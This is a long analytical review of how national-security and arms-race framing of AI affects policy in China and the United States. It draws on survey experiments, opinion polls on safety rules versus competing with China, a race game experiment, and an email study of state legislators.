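*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that China's central government, though authoritarian, presents AI as a security matter to mobilize four audiences: local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. These audiences are receptive because of old anxieties about China's technological weakness, the Communist Party's concern for its own hold on power, and the rivalry with the United States. The strategy has worked, but Zeng thinks it could make China more inward-looking and damage the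 AI industry that the government wants to build.

If Zeng is right, much Chinese talk of AI and national security is meant for people in China. But American officials can read it too and may take it as a sign of hostile intent, which would add to the self-reinforcing exchange that Heeks and He discuss.

The Chinese case also shows that security language can lead to more regulation. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), the success of OpenAI's chatbot made Chinese authorities fear both that they were falling behind and that generative AI would threaten the official ideology. They responded with rules for generative AI. Although the fear of falling behind encourages faster development, the fear that chatbots will contradict the party is a reason to control what companies release. Americans who argue that China will never restrain its developers overlook this second fear.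 However, rules that protect the party's authority do not necessarily make AI safer for anyone else.

Some Chinese institutions also speak about humanity. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025, as saying that AI governance is "vital to the future of humanity". One of the institute's leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, has warned of existential risks. MIRI, an American organisation, finds such statements encouraging. One reason for caution is Vuori's point that a state can use claims about humanity to raise its own standing among the major powers. The statements are good evidence that Chinese officials find the argument respectable, but weaker evidence that they would accept limits because of it.

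### Can securitization theory be wrong?

If a researcher's only evidence that Congress has accepted Chinese AI as a threat to national survival is that it approved exceptional measures, she can't use that acceptance to explain the measures. She needs independent evidence of it. The 1998 book offers only the vague standard that the claim must "gain enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible.

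Researchers have tried treating a change in policy as the sign that an issue has become a matter of security, but nobody has settled how large the change must be. Exceptional measures are not a reliable test either. Balzacq and colleagues cite Tugba Basaran's work on the zones where airports hold migrants, which governments set up through ordinary laws. They also find that researchers have mostly chosen successful cases, which makes it hard to learn why warnings fail. Wæver himself admitted, in a passage quoted by Stritzel (2007), that empirical studies using securitization theory "do not follow a standardised format".

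Some scholars defend the theory as a definition of what it means for an issue to become a security matter, rather than a way to make predictions. A definition can be useful or useless without being false, so this answers the objection. But it also means we cannot use the theory to predict whether calling AI an arms race will make Congress reject a safety test.

Other defenders want better evidence. Balzacq (2018) calls for a return to empirical work to resolve the field's theoretical disputes. The dissertation *Social Securitization Theory* draws on 32 empirical studies to work out what audiences do, and gives them a much larger part in the process. Once researchers specify the audience, they can also recognise failed attempts to persuade it, such as Blair's with the British public.

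To test the theory fairly on AI, researchers could start before the debate by choosing an audience, such as the members of one Senate committee, and asking them whether they think a rival's AI threatens the country's survival. They would then see whether the members who say yes are more willing than their colleagues to waive rules they normally defend, such as those requiring public hearings or environmental review. If they were not, the theory would have failed in that committee.

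### Secrecy and military control

The Copenhagen School was wary of turning more issues into security issues. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes its members' worry that talk of security puts the state at the centre and leads to excessive responses outside legal and political limits. Wæver warned in 1993 that governments could use such talk to expand their own power. Buzan and his co-authors thought the better long-term aim was to return issues to ordinary bargaining.

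The evidence for this worry is easy to overstate, because secrecy and freedom from normal rules are part of what theorists mean by exceptional measures. The record so far is mixed on whether calling AI a security issue tends to lead to such measures. The proposal for an AI Manhattan Project fits the worry well. But Biden's order, which named national security among its concerns, relied mostly on regulation, and Chinese fears about ChatGPT led to rules for companies.

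Security language can also serve private interests. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that AI companies moved from talking generally about the technology's effects to warning about China because they wanted to avoid unwelcome regulation and win government business. Companies do have this incentive, but executives who gain from such warnings may still believe them.

Speaking for humanity can still lead to excessive power. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to Sears that somebody has to decide what humanity is and needs, and that the most powerful states probably would. They fear that governments would apply the habits of national security to the whole planet. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on dangerous technologies, which they read as leading to worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing. An international halt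 to AI development might need inspectors in data centers and records of who owns advanced chips. Whether that would amount to the surveillance Hobson and Corry fear depends on what the inspectors could look at and who could overrule them.

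## What experiments find when people read about an AI race

The most direct test of how arms-race language affects opinion on AI policy is still an online survey from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. The survey, which Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, told 2,000 American adults about an AI arms race with China.

Every participant first read a one-sentence statement that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The rest also read one of three short articles, chosen at random.

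The first article was about staying ahead of China. It reported calls for the government to invest much more in AI and work with technology companies, and it quoted a leaked White House memo that compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The second was about the risk of war. It warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not fully understand or control, and it ended with Elon Musk calling national competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of World War Three". The third, about common humanity, repeated that warning word for word but ended with Stephen Hawking saying AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, or a force for good if people managed it properly.

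Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The averages below come from the published answers and exclude people who said they didn't know.

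| Text after the opening sentence | Invest more in military AI: agree | Average | Cooperate with China: agree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | +0.62 | 49% | +0.55 |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | +0.54 | 46% | +0.44 |
| Risk of war | 46% | +0.43 | 50% | +0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | +0.61 | 51% | +0.60 |

Zhang and Dafoe found only one clear effect, which was that the article on the risk of war reduced support for military investment.

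### How large the effect was

They write that this article reduced agreement "by 27%", but don't say what the 27 percent is a share of. It can't mean percentage points, because agreement fell only from 49 to 46 percent, while disagreement rose from 14 to 20 percent. The average fell by 0.19 points, or 31 percent of the control group's average, which is close to 27 percent but doesn't match it.

Expressing this fall as a percentage is misleading because zero on the scale only means "neither agree nor disagree". If the control group had averaged 0.20 instead of 0.62, the same fall of 0.19 would have been a 95 percent drop. The description in the report's summary, that the article "slightly decreases" support, is much more accurate.

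The effect is also uncertain. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 0.16 points either way, so the true fall could be anything from almost nothing to about 0.35. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons with the control group. If none of the articles had any effect, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison would look significant, assuming the six are independent, which they aren't quite. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which is reassuring, but one moderately clear result out of six is weak evidence.

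### What the control group had already read

The article about staying ahead of China didn't make people more supportive of military AI. Their support was slightly lower than the control group's, though chance could easily explain the gap. The study can't show what effect it has to tell people that an arms race is beginning, because every respondent, including the control group, read that in the opening sentence. The statement about military investment then reminded everyone of the danger of falling behind.

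Many respondents probably already believed China was strong in AI. In another part of the survey, 53 percent of those who rated Chinese AI research called it above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those who rated American research.

The Musk and Hawking articles contained the same warning, but average support for military investment was 0.43 after the Musk article and 0.61 after the Hawking article, possibly because Musk blamed the competition, whereas Hawking blamed AI itself and added that people could manage it. The statement on investment already included the caveat that more spending might worsen the arms race, and Musk had given readers a reason to care about that. The two men also had different reputations, so some readers may have been responding to the speaker.

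No article clearly changed support for cooperation, the nearest thing in the survey to a safety measure. The survey's statement on cooperation included both common safety standards and joint work between American and Chinese laboratories as examples, so someone who liked the standards but distrusted Chinese laboratories had no good way to answer. The survey also didn't ask about testing before release, so its results have little bearing on a bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's.

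Most people also didn't treat the two statements as opposites. The correlation between the answers was only −0.05, so people who wanted more military investment were barely less likely than others to want cooperation. The correlation was somewhat stronger among readers of the Musk article, at −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*.

### Articles about benefits and dangers

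Reading a single sentence about AI seems to change few minds. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment, 58 percent of people who read no framing sentence supported developing AI. Support was 59 percent among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55 percent among those who read that it could spell the end of humanity.

In May 2024, researchers tested longer texts, using mock news articles of just over 400 words. Of about 3,000 Americans, 829 read an article about the benefits of AI, 877 read one about its dangers and 1,330 read only a definition. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the article about dangers mentioned serious errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance. The table gives the effects on four answers, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

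| Answer | After the article on benefits | After the article on dangers |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve jobs, health care and other parts of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The article on dangers changed people's expectations about AI almost four times as much as it changed their support for regulation. This fits the distinction between belief and support, although people who already wanted regulation also had less room to increase their support.

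Contrary to the researchers' prediction, reading about AI's benefits did not make people less interested in regulation. However, positive messages about AI and the environment did lower support for regulation in an experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. If the first result holds more widely, politicians may not weaken the case for safety rules just by praising AI. They may also need to explain why rules would put the benefits at risk, as the race frame does.

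The way participants were screened may have distorted these figures. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article to read. The article groups may therefore have contained more patient people, or people more interested in AI. The effects are probably real, since the two articles moved most answers in opposite directions, but their exact sizes are less certain than the decimal places make them look. Each article also combined many arguments, so it is impossible to tell which ones affected people's answers.

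A message test by advocacy groups suggests that people respond differently depending on which danger a message describes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed messages about AI to 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Hawking's warning about civilization also had no clear effect in 2018. But Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for messages that would move people to act, and a message that mobilises few people might still persuade a senator.

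### Reminders of rivalry with another country

Neither set of mock articles was about competition between countries. No large experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied whether people read about a race, an arms race or China, and then measured their support for AI safety measures. This is a serious gap, because such an experiment would be cheap by the standards of political research and would test a very common claim. Polls like Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* don't fill it, because they give every voter the same choice between strict rules and a lead over China.

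The closest recent experiment concerned privacy. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies and strengthened the belief that data helps Chinese companies compete in AI.

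These people gave up some protection for themselves after thinking about a national rivalry, much as the race frame might lead an American to give up a safety test. Because people's beliefs also changed, Lee and colleagues didn't isolate a change in weights. They think nationalism explains the result, because the effect was stronger among men and people with a college education. This evidence is suggestive at best, since these groups differ from other people in many ways besides nationalism.

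Nationalism could also affect which AI systems people worry about. In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) argues that the same nationalist feelings can lead people to reject foreign technology and support their own country's. An American who thinks this way might want strict tests for Chinese models and none for American ones. Researchers who asked only about "AI regulation" would combine these two opinions and could miss both.

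People may also accept higher costs when they think about a technological rival. Singer (2024) draws this conclusion in *Public Opinion and National Security* from survey experiments in countries involved in international technology disputes. This willingness may not extend to safety measures, even though they also cost money, because people who will pay more to keep an advantage over a rival may refuse to give up part of that advantage for testing.

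Two small experiments asked people to imagine being an American president whose advisers recommended an immediate military strike because a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. The first, reported in *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, had 42 participants from an online group interested in AI risk. Those who read the scenario gave higher odds that the two countries would someday cooperate. For example, their average estimate that the countries would pause AI development together was 19 percent, against 13 percent in the control group. These are forecasts, so they don't show whether the scenario made participants want a pause.

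The other experiment used a similar scenario with about 40 Americans and asked what they wanted. It found no significant change in support for cooperation, which was already above 5 on a 7-point scale, leaving little room for an increase. Conservatives were far more willing than liberals to order the strike (90 percent against 20 percent), but the two groups' views on cooperation were indistinguishable. With about 20 people in each group, both experiments were too small to detect an effect of ordinary size.

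Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a far larger experiment, with 14,239 people in seven countries, but varied the proposed rules instead of the description of competition. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals with randomly assigned features. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The United States was among the countries where this preference was strongest, while in China it was not statistically significant.

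Respondents in five of the countries preferred international to national regulation. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national regulation, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. This explanation would fit the race frame well, but China and the United States differ from the other five countries in many ways besides AI, and researchers can't randomly assign respondents to countries.

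### Playing a race instead of reading about one

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants each played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 units, or each won 50 if they were level.

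A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned. Her chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, even though the higher risk made Unsafe much less rewarding. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each when the maximum was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. Two who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered the comparison between 60 and 90 percent in advance and added the 10 percent version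 later. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, her odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if her opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The invented senator similarly opposed a safety test until she believed the rival would have to take it too.

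The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that ignored first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates lean slightly the other way, with being ahead associated with more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns don't establish causes, because each choice depends on everything both players did earlier.

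A simulation in the same paper roughly reproduces how often people chose Unsafe, using players who either never change their choice or copy their opponent's last move. It fits best when successful strategies spread only weakly and players often switch strategies at random. The simulation therefore offers a possible explanation of the results but does not strongly test it.

All the participants had a rival and read the same description of the competition, so the game provides evidence about competitive position, not wording. It can't show that competition makes people less careful, because nobody played alone. It also leaves out much of the purpose of a safety test, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a company that releases a dangerous model can hurt people who had no part in the race.

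### Security language on other subjects

Experiments on foreign policy provide more evidence about the effects of wording, though they did not involve AI. Preliminary results from one experiment on trade suggested that information about a power gap between countries did the most to make people see trade as a security matter. However, merely mentioning the economic drawbacks of trade could also make people see it that way, even when the trading partner was Canada.

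If Canadian trade can start to look like a threat, readers may not keep the race frame and the arms-race frame apart. Some listeners might think of weapons even when a senator talks only about market share. An experiment that compares the two frames should ask people afterwards whether they see China as a competitor or as a danger. Otherwise a null result could mean either that the frames have the same effect or that readers interpreted one as the other.

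In another experiment, warnings about the threat from China made Democrats and Republicans more assertive on foreign policy by similar amounts. This suggests that a speech about an arms race could sway members of both parties, although voters who want a firmer line on China haven't necessarily turned against safety tests.

The source of a warning may matter more when people are also asked to give something up. In *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, bin Oslan (2025) argues that citizens may accept limits on civil liberties if politicians from their own party call for them in the name of national security. To test this, bin Oslan gave 3,281 Americans accounts of a possible conflict with China and randomly varied the source. The same design could separate the effect of race language about AI from the effect of partisan cues.

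### Effect sizes and the missing experiment

Both American experiments that measured policy opinions on a scale found small effects. The Musk article reduced support for military investment by about 5 percent of the scale's length, and the 2024 article on dangers raised support for regulation by about 3.5 percent. Nobody knows whether a text about an AI race would have a larger or smaller effect. The effect might be smaller because Americans have already heard so much about China, or larger because the text would give them a specific reason to object to delay.

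An effect of this size could still matter in a close vote, but it is hard to detect. Suppose 70 percent of people support mandatory testing and a race text lowers that to 66 percent. Researchers would need slightly more than 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of finding the difference. Comparing the race, arms-race and infrastructure frames with a neutral text would require four groups, or more than 8,000 people, about four times as many as Zhang and Dafoe had.

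Researchers would also have to survey the same people again some weeks later. Zhang and Dafoe measured opinions immediately after people read the articles, as did the 2024 researchers, so neither experiment shows whether the effects lasted. If the race text kept three-quarters of its effect, as the minimum wage information roughly did, the difference at the second survey would be only 3 points, and researchers would need nearly twice as many people to detect it. Americans also hear about the AI race repeatedly, from politicians they like and dislike, so the effect of reading one text in a survey may be a poor guide to the effect of years of exposure.

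## Why polls on safety and beating China disagree

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 American registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the country's lead over China, and most chose the rules. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September seemed to contradict this. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's report that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk.

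The two results are only four points apart, so they may be closer than calling 52 percent a majority and 48 percent a split makes them look. People probably hadn't become more relaxed about AI between the polls, because Politico ran its poll during the September alarm about hacking by AI agents. But the questions differed, since Change Research asked about rules and Politico asked about slowing down. A voter might think a rule would cause a few weeks' delay and prevent a lot of harm, whereas slowing down sounds like just the delay.

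### What each question gave people to weigh

Politico also asked about a pause without mentioning other countries. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 48 percent said AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because of the benefits. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 2024 Harris voters preferred a pause by 58 to 28 percent, and Trump voters by only 44 to 40.

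Support for a pause was below half even when nobody mentioned China, so fear of falling behind can't be the whole reason the polls disagree.

Other pollsters have found much larger majorities for caution. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a similar result from a 2025 Gallup survey. A Fox News poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) also found a large majority for caution, even though its question mentioned China.

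| Poll | Offered in favour of caution | Offered against it | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% for, 9% against |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), 2025 | Rules for safety and data security | Slower development | 80% for, 9% against |
| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks to the U.S. | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% for, 20% against |
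| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority for |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks | The benefits of advanced AI | 48% for, 31% against |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk to humanity | Possibly falling behind | Split |

The Fox result suggests that mentioning China is not enough to turn people against caution. Fox's pollsters never told voters that a careful approach would make the United States lose its lead, so someone could choose it and still expect the country to stay ahead. Describing the approach as careful also made it more appealing, since few people want to be careless.

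The severity of the proposed measure seems to matter as well. Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Together that is 77 percent, compared with the 48 percent who chose a pause in Politico's poll. Many Americans who reject a pause would probably accept a milder measure.

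An older poll by America's New Majority Project gives the most direct evidence of how thinking about China changes opinion, because it asked the same people the same question twice. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted the fastest possible development rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, though half still preferred limits. The race frame should produce a change like this, but the poll had no control group that answered twice without hearing about China. Asking people again right after a warning also suggests to them that the pollster expects a different answer.

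Questions about losing the lead are also flawed because few Americans think their country has one. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 12 percent said the United States was more advanced in AI than China and 36 percent said the reverse. The rest thought the two were level or weren't sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead might choose strict rules because she sees no lead to lose, or reject them because she wants to catch up. Pollsters could identify these respondents by first asking which country is ahead.

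### Voters who want both

In the Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed, so at least 59 percent must have said both. In March 2025, Change Research also found majorities for both stricter rules and an American lead. These answers are consistent, because a person can want two things and still prefer one when she has to choose. But a forced choice doesn't show how strongly she prefers it or let her say that the country can have both.

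RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that Americans want to win. In a survey of 2,000 people, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND asked whether the public sees AI as a competition the country must win and concluded the answer was "a resounding yes".

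Support looks much lower in Pew's June 2026 survey, where 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, bringing the total to 77 percent. The different scales could explain most of the gap between the surveys, because someone who told Pew "somewhat important" might well have chosen a 6 or a 7 on RAND's scale. Both surveys are consistent with about four in ten Americans caring a great deal about leadership and another third caring moderately.

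RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, even after controlling for sex, education and age. They were not noticeably more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that people value American leadership mainly because they see opportunities in the technology, while their worry about Chinese leadership comes from their general view of China.

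If this is right, a speech about the AI race could appeal both to AI enthusiasts who know little about China and to people who distrust China but know little about AI. But the survey shows only a correlation, and people who already like AI are more likely to use it and so become familiar with it.

An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026 is better evidence of how people rank their priorities. It asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could have called all of them important.

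In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) adds that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave human control a high priority, but Republicans cared more about competing with other countries. The ratings don't measure what anyone would give up. A voter might put human control first and still think a particular test improves it too little to justify a delay.

### Eight questions about oversight

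The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight questions, and says this support persists when the framing changes.

The 78 percent chose mandatory safety standards over no regulation. The option for standards, as worded in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), promised guardrails that would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from escaping human control. The institute writes that it generally paired each option with its strongest objection, but this question did not mention cost, delay, China or any other objection to the standards.

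The 59 percent supported having government experts test AI for national security risks. On this question, the institute did include the critics' view that testing could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over private companies.

Only one question about safety standards included an objection that named China. Respondents were asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared standards, and were told that opponents feared China would carry on without restrictions. Fifty-five percent were in favour and 26 percent against. The institute left this question out of its eight; including it would have lowered the bottom of the range to 55 percent.

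We can't attribute the lower figure to China, because voters are split on cooperating with other countries in general. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI and 49 percent wanted it to act alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone.

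The AI Policy Institute itself writes that support depends on how it framed the question. But unlike a randomized experiment, its survey can't show which part of the question matters, because the questions differed in the measure they proposed, who would carry it out, what the alternative was and which objections they mentioned.

Everyone in the AI Policy Institute's poll seems to have answered all eight questions, although the institute says it ran split-sample experiments, in which random parts of the sample answer different versions of a question. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show about 1,007 people answering each of six questions, and the toplines don't mark the other two as going to only part of the sample. If respondents answered in the published order, they had read about biological weapons in five earlier questions before they were asked about a bill on mandatory testing, which 71 percent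 supported.

### Republicans and security wording

Republicans in the survey were more likely than Democrats to support several measures that the institute described in terms of security. Support was 72 to 61 percent for export controls, 65 to 56 for national-security testing and 71 to 65 for making companies protect their systems from foreign governments. This is roughly what we would expect if the arms-race frame made some safety measures more attractive to Republicans.

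The evidence is weak, however, because the survey included only 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats. The margin of error on a gap between the parties is nine or ten points, by a rough calculation that allows for the weighting, so chance could easily explain every gap except the one on export controls.

There are also counterexamples. When voters chose whether the government should help companies develop AI quickly or review models for dangers such as nuclear attacks, 74 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans chose the review. On another question, 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans put keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies ahead of developers' freedom to innovate.

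Distrust of the Trump administration might explain the gap on testing better than security language does. Among Democrats, 56 percent supported tests by government experts, but 72 percent supported the bill that would require companies to run the tests. The difference was smaller among Republicans, at 65 percent versus 72 percent. In the same survey, 86 percent of Democrats strongly disapproved of Trump's performance as president, so some may have supported testing but not wanted his administration to be in charge of it.

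Security wording may also appeal to both parties because it describes the danger that worries more people. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents harming it on their own.

### How questions inflate support

In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. When respondents had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones, 63 percent chose the ban. Only 21 percent chose it over mandatory guardrails. A journalist who reported either figure without the alternative would badly mislead readers about how many Americans want a ban. The institute's questions about data centres show a similar drop when the alternative changes.

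The choice of alternative can also affect how divided the parties look. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans preferred the ban to no regulation, a gap of 17 points. When the alternative was guardrails, the gap shrank to 8 points. The institute says the widest partisan gap in its survey was 11 points, on export controls, but its own toplines contradict that claim.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. This tendency could have affected the institute's three highest results, which all came from asking people to agree or disagree. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84 percent that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 82 percent that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

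But agreement bias would have to be very large to create majorities of this size. If one in ten respondents agreed with everything and 80 percent of the others sincerely agreed that companies should wait, the poll would show 82 percent agreement, only two points above the sincere figure. If only half of the others sincerely agreed, almost two-thirds of respondents would have to agree with everything to produce the same 82 percent.

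A more serious problem is that the statement about losing control combined a belief, that the risk was serious, with a policy, that Congress should make sure somebody addressed it. Someone who doubts that the risk is serious but thinks Congress should look into it had no accurate answer to give, and neither did someone who fears losing control but expects Congress to make things worse.

Sponsors can influence poll results without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask, which objections to include and which answers to headline. The AI Policy Institute presented its polling in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* as evidence that voters "want lawmakers to act", so it had a reason to prefer questions that produced large majorities. The 78 percent appears in the first chart of its June report, but the result on international standards gets half a sentence.

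But organisations with other interests have found similar majorities. Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works to strengthen American competitiveness in technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about regulation without a trade-off, and 65 percent said the government had done too little. Fox News found in May 2026 that voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 80 to 19 percent. A sponsor's choices may explain the difference between 78 percent in one survey and 65 percent in another, but they can't explain why almost every survey finds a majority for some kind of regulation.

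### What voters let officials do

Few Americans care enough about AI to vote based on it. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but they were barely more likely than voters overall to name AI as one of their two most important issues (about 7 percent versus 6 percent).

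In a July poll by Puck (2026), 4 percent of respondents named AI as their first or second issue. Both polls came before the September alarm, so the share may have risen since. But in PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten voters in the November midterms named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues.

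An official who wants to block safety rules therefore has little to fear from voters. Even a voter who is unhappy about AI may not know which party to support, since 39 percent of adults told AP-NORC they trusted neither party to handle it well. A senator who votes for mandatory testing has even less to fear from most voters, including Republicans, 72 percent of whom supported the testing bill in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

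A pause is riskier because Trump voters were almost evenly divided about it even when Politico's pollsters didn't mention China, and Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership. A Republican senator who voted for a pause could expect a primary opponent to accuse him of letting China win. No pollster has shown how voters would respond to that accusation from a politician they trust.

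Voters' priorities could also change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion. He says that before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, polls showed the decision would be unpopular but gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans. A serious AI accident could similarly turn a weakly held view into a reason to vote against somebody. An official who expects such an accident might therefore support testing now, even though hardly any voters are demanding it.

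## What moves legislators and officials

A senator who expects few voters to care how she votes on AI will still hear from party leaders, lobbyists and colleagues. Only one large field experiment appears to have tested whether legislators respond differently when a message describes AI as a competition, and it measured their interest in the subject, not their opinions.

### Emails to 7,300 legislators

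In late 2021, the political scientists Schiff and Schiff and a nonpartisan think tank emailed the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, offering material about AI and a place at a webinar that December. Each legislator received one of six versions at random. There were three kinds of email, and each came in two forms, one stressing economic and geopolitical competition and the other social and ethical problems. The first kind told a story, such as an account of growing competition between the United States and China, or of the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. The second gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The third, sent to a control group, gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

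In their 2023 article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if someone in the office clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. According to the abstract, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control group, and stories by 34 percent.

These are relative increases, and neither the abstract nor the researchers' summary gives the share of the control group that engaged. If that share was 10 percent, stories raised engagement to 13.4 percent, or one extra office for every 29 emails. If it was 2 percent, stories raised engagement to about 2.7 percent, or one extra office for every 147 emails. Either way, the difference between 28 and 34 percent is too small to show that stories work better than facts.

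The competition emails and the ethics emails drew similar engagement among legislators of both parties. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because officials talk so much about innovation when they discuss AI. But the experiment could have missed a difference between the two themes of up to an eighth if about 12 percent of offices engaged overall, or of more than a quarter if only 2.4 percent did. Every version also stressed one theme or the other, so we can't tell whether either attracts more interest than a plain description of AI.

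Engagement indicates attention but does not show belief or support. A legislator who thinks fears about facial recognition are overblown might open the Williams story to prepare a rebuttal, and the person who clicked may have been an aide. Accepting the webinar invitation also did not conflict with winning a competition. In terms of the expectancy-value model, the emails may have brought a consideration to mind, but nobody measured how much weight it received relative to other considerations.

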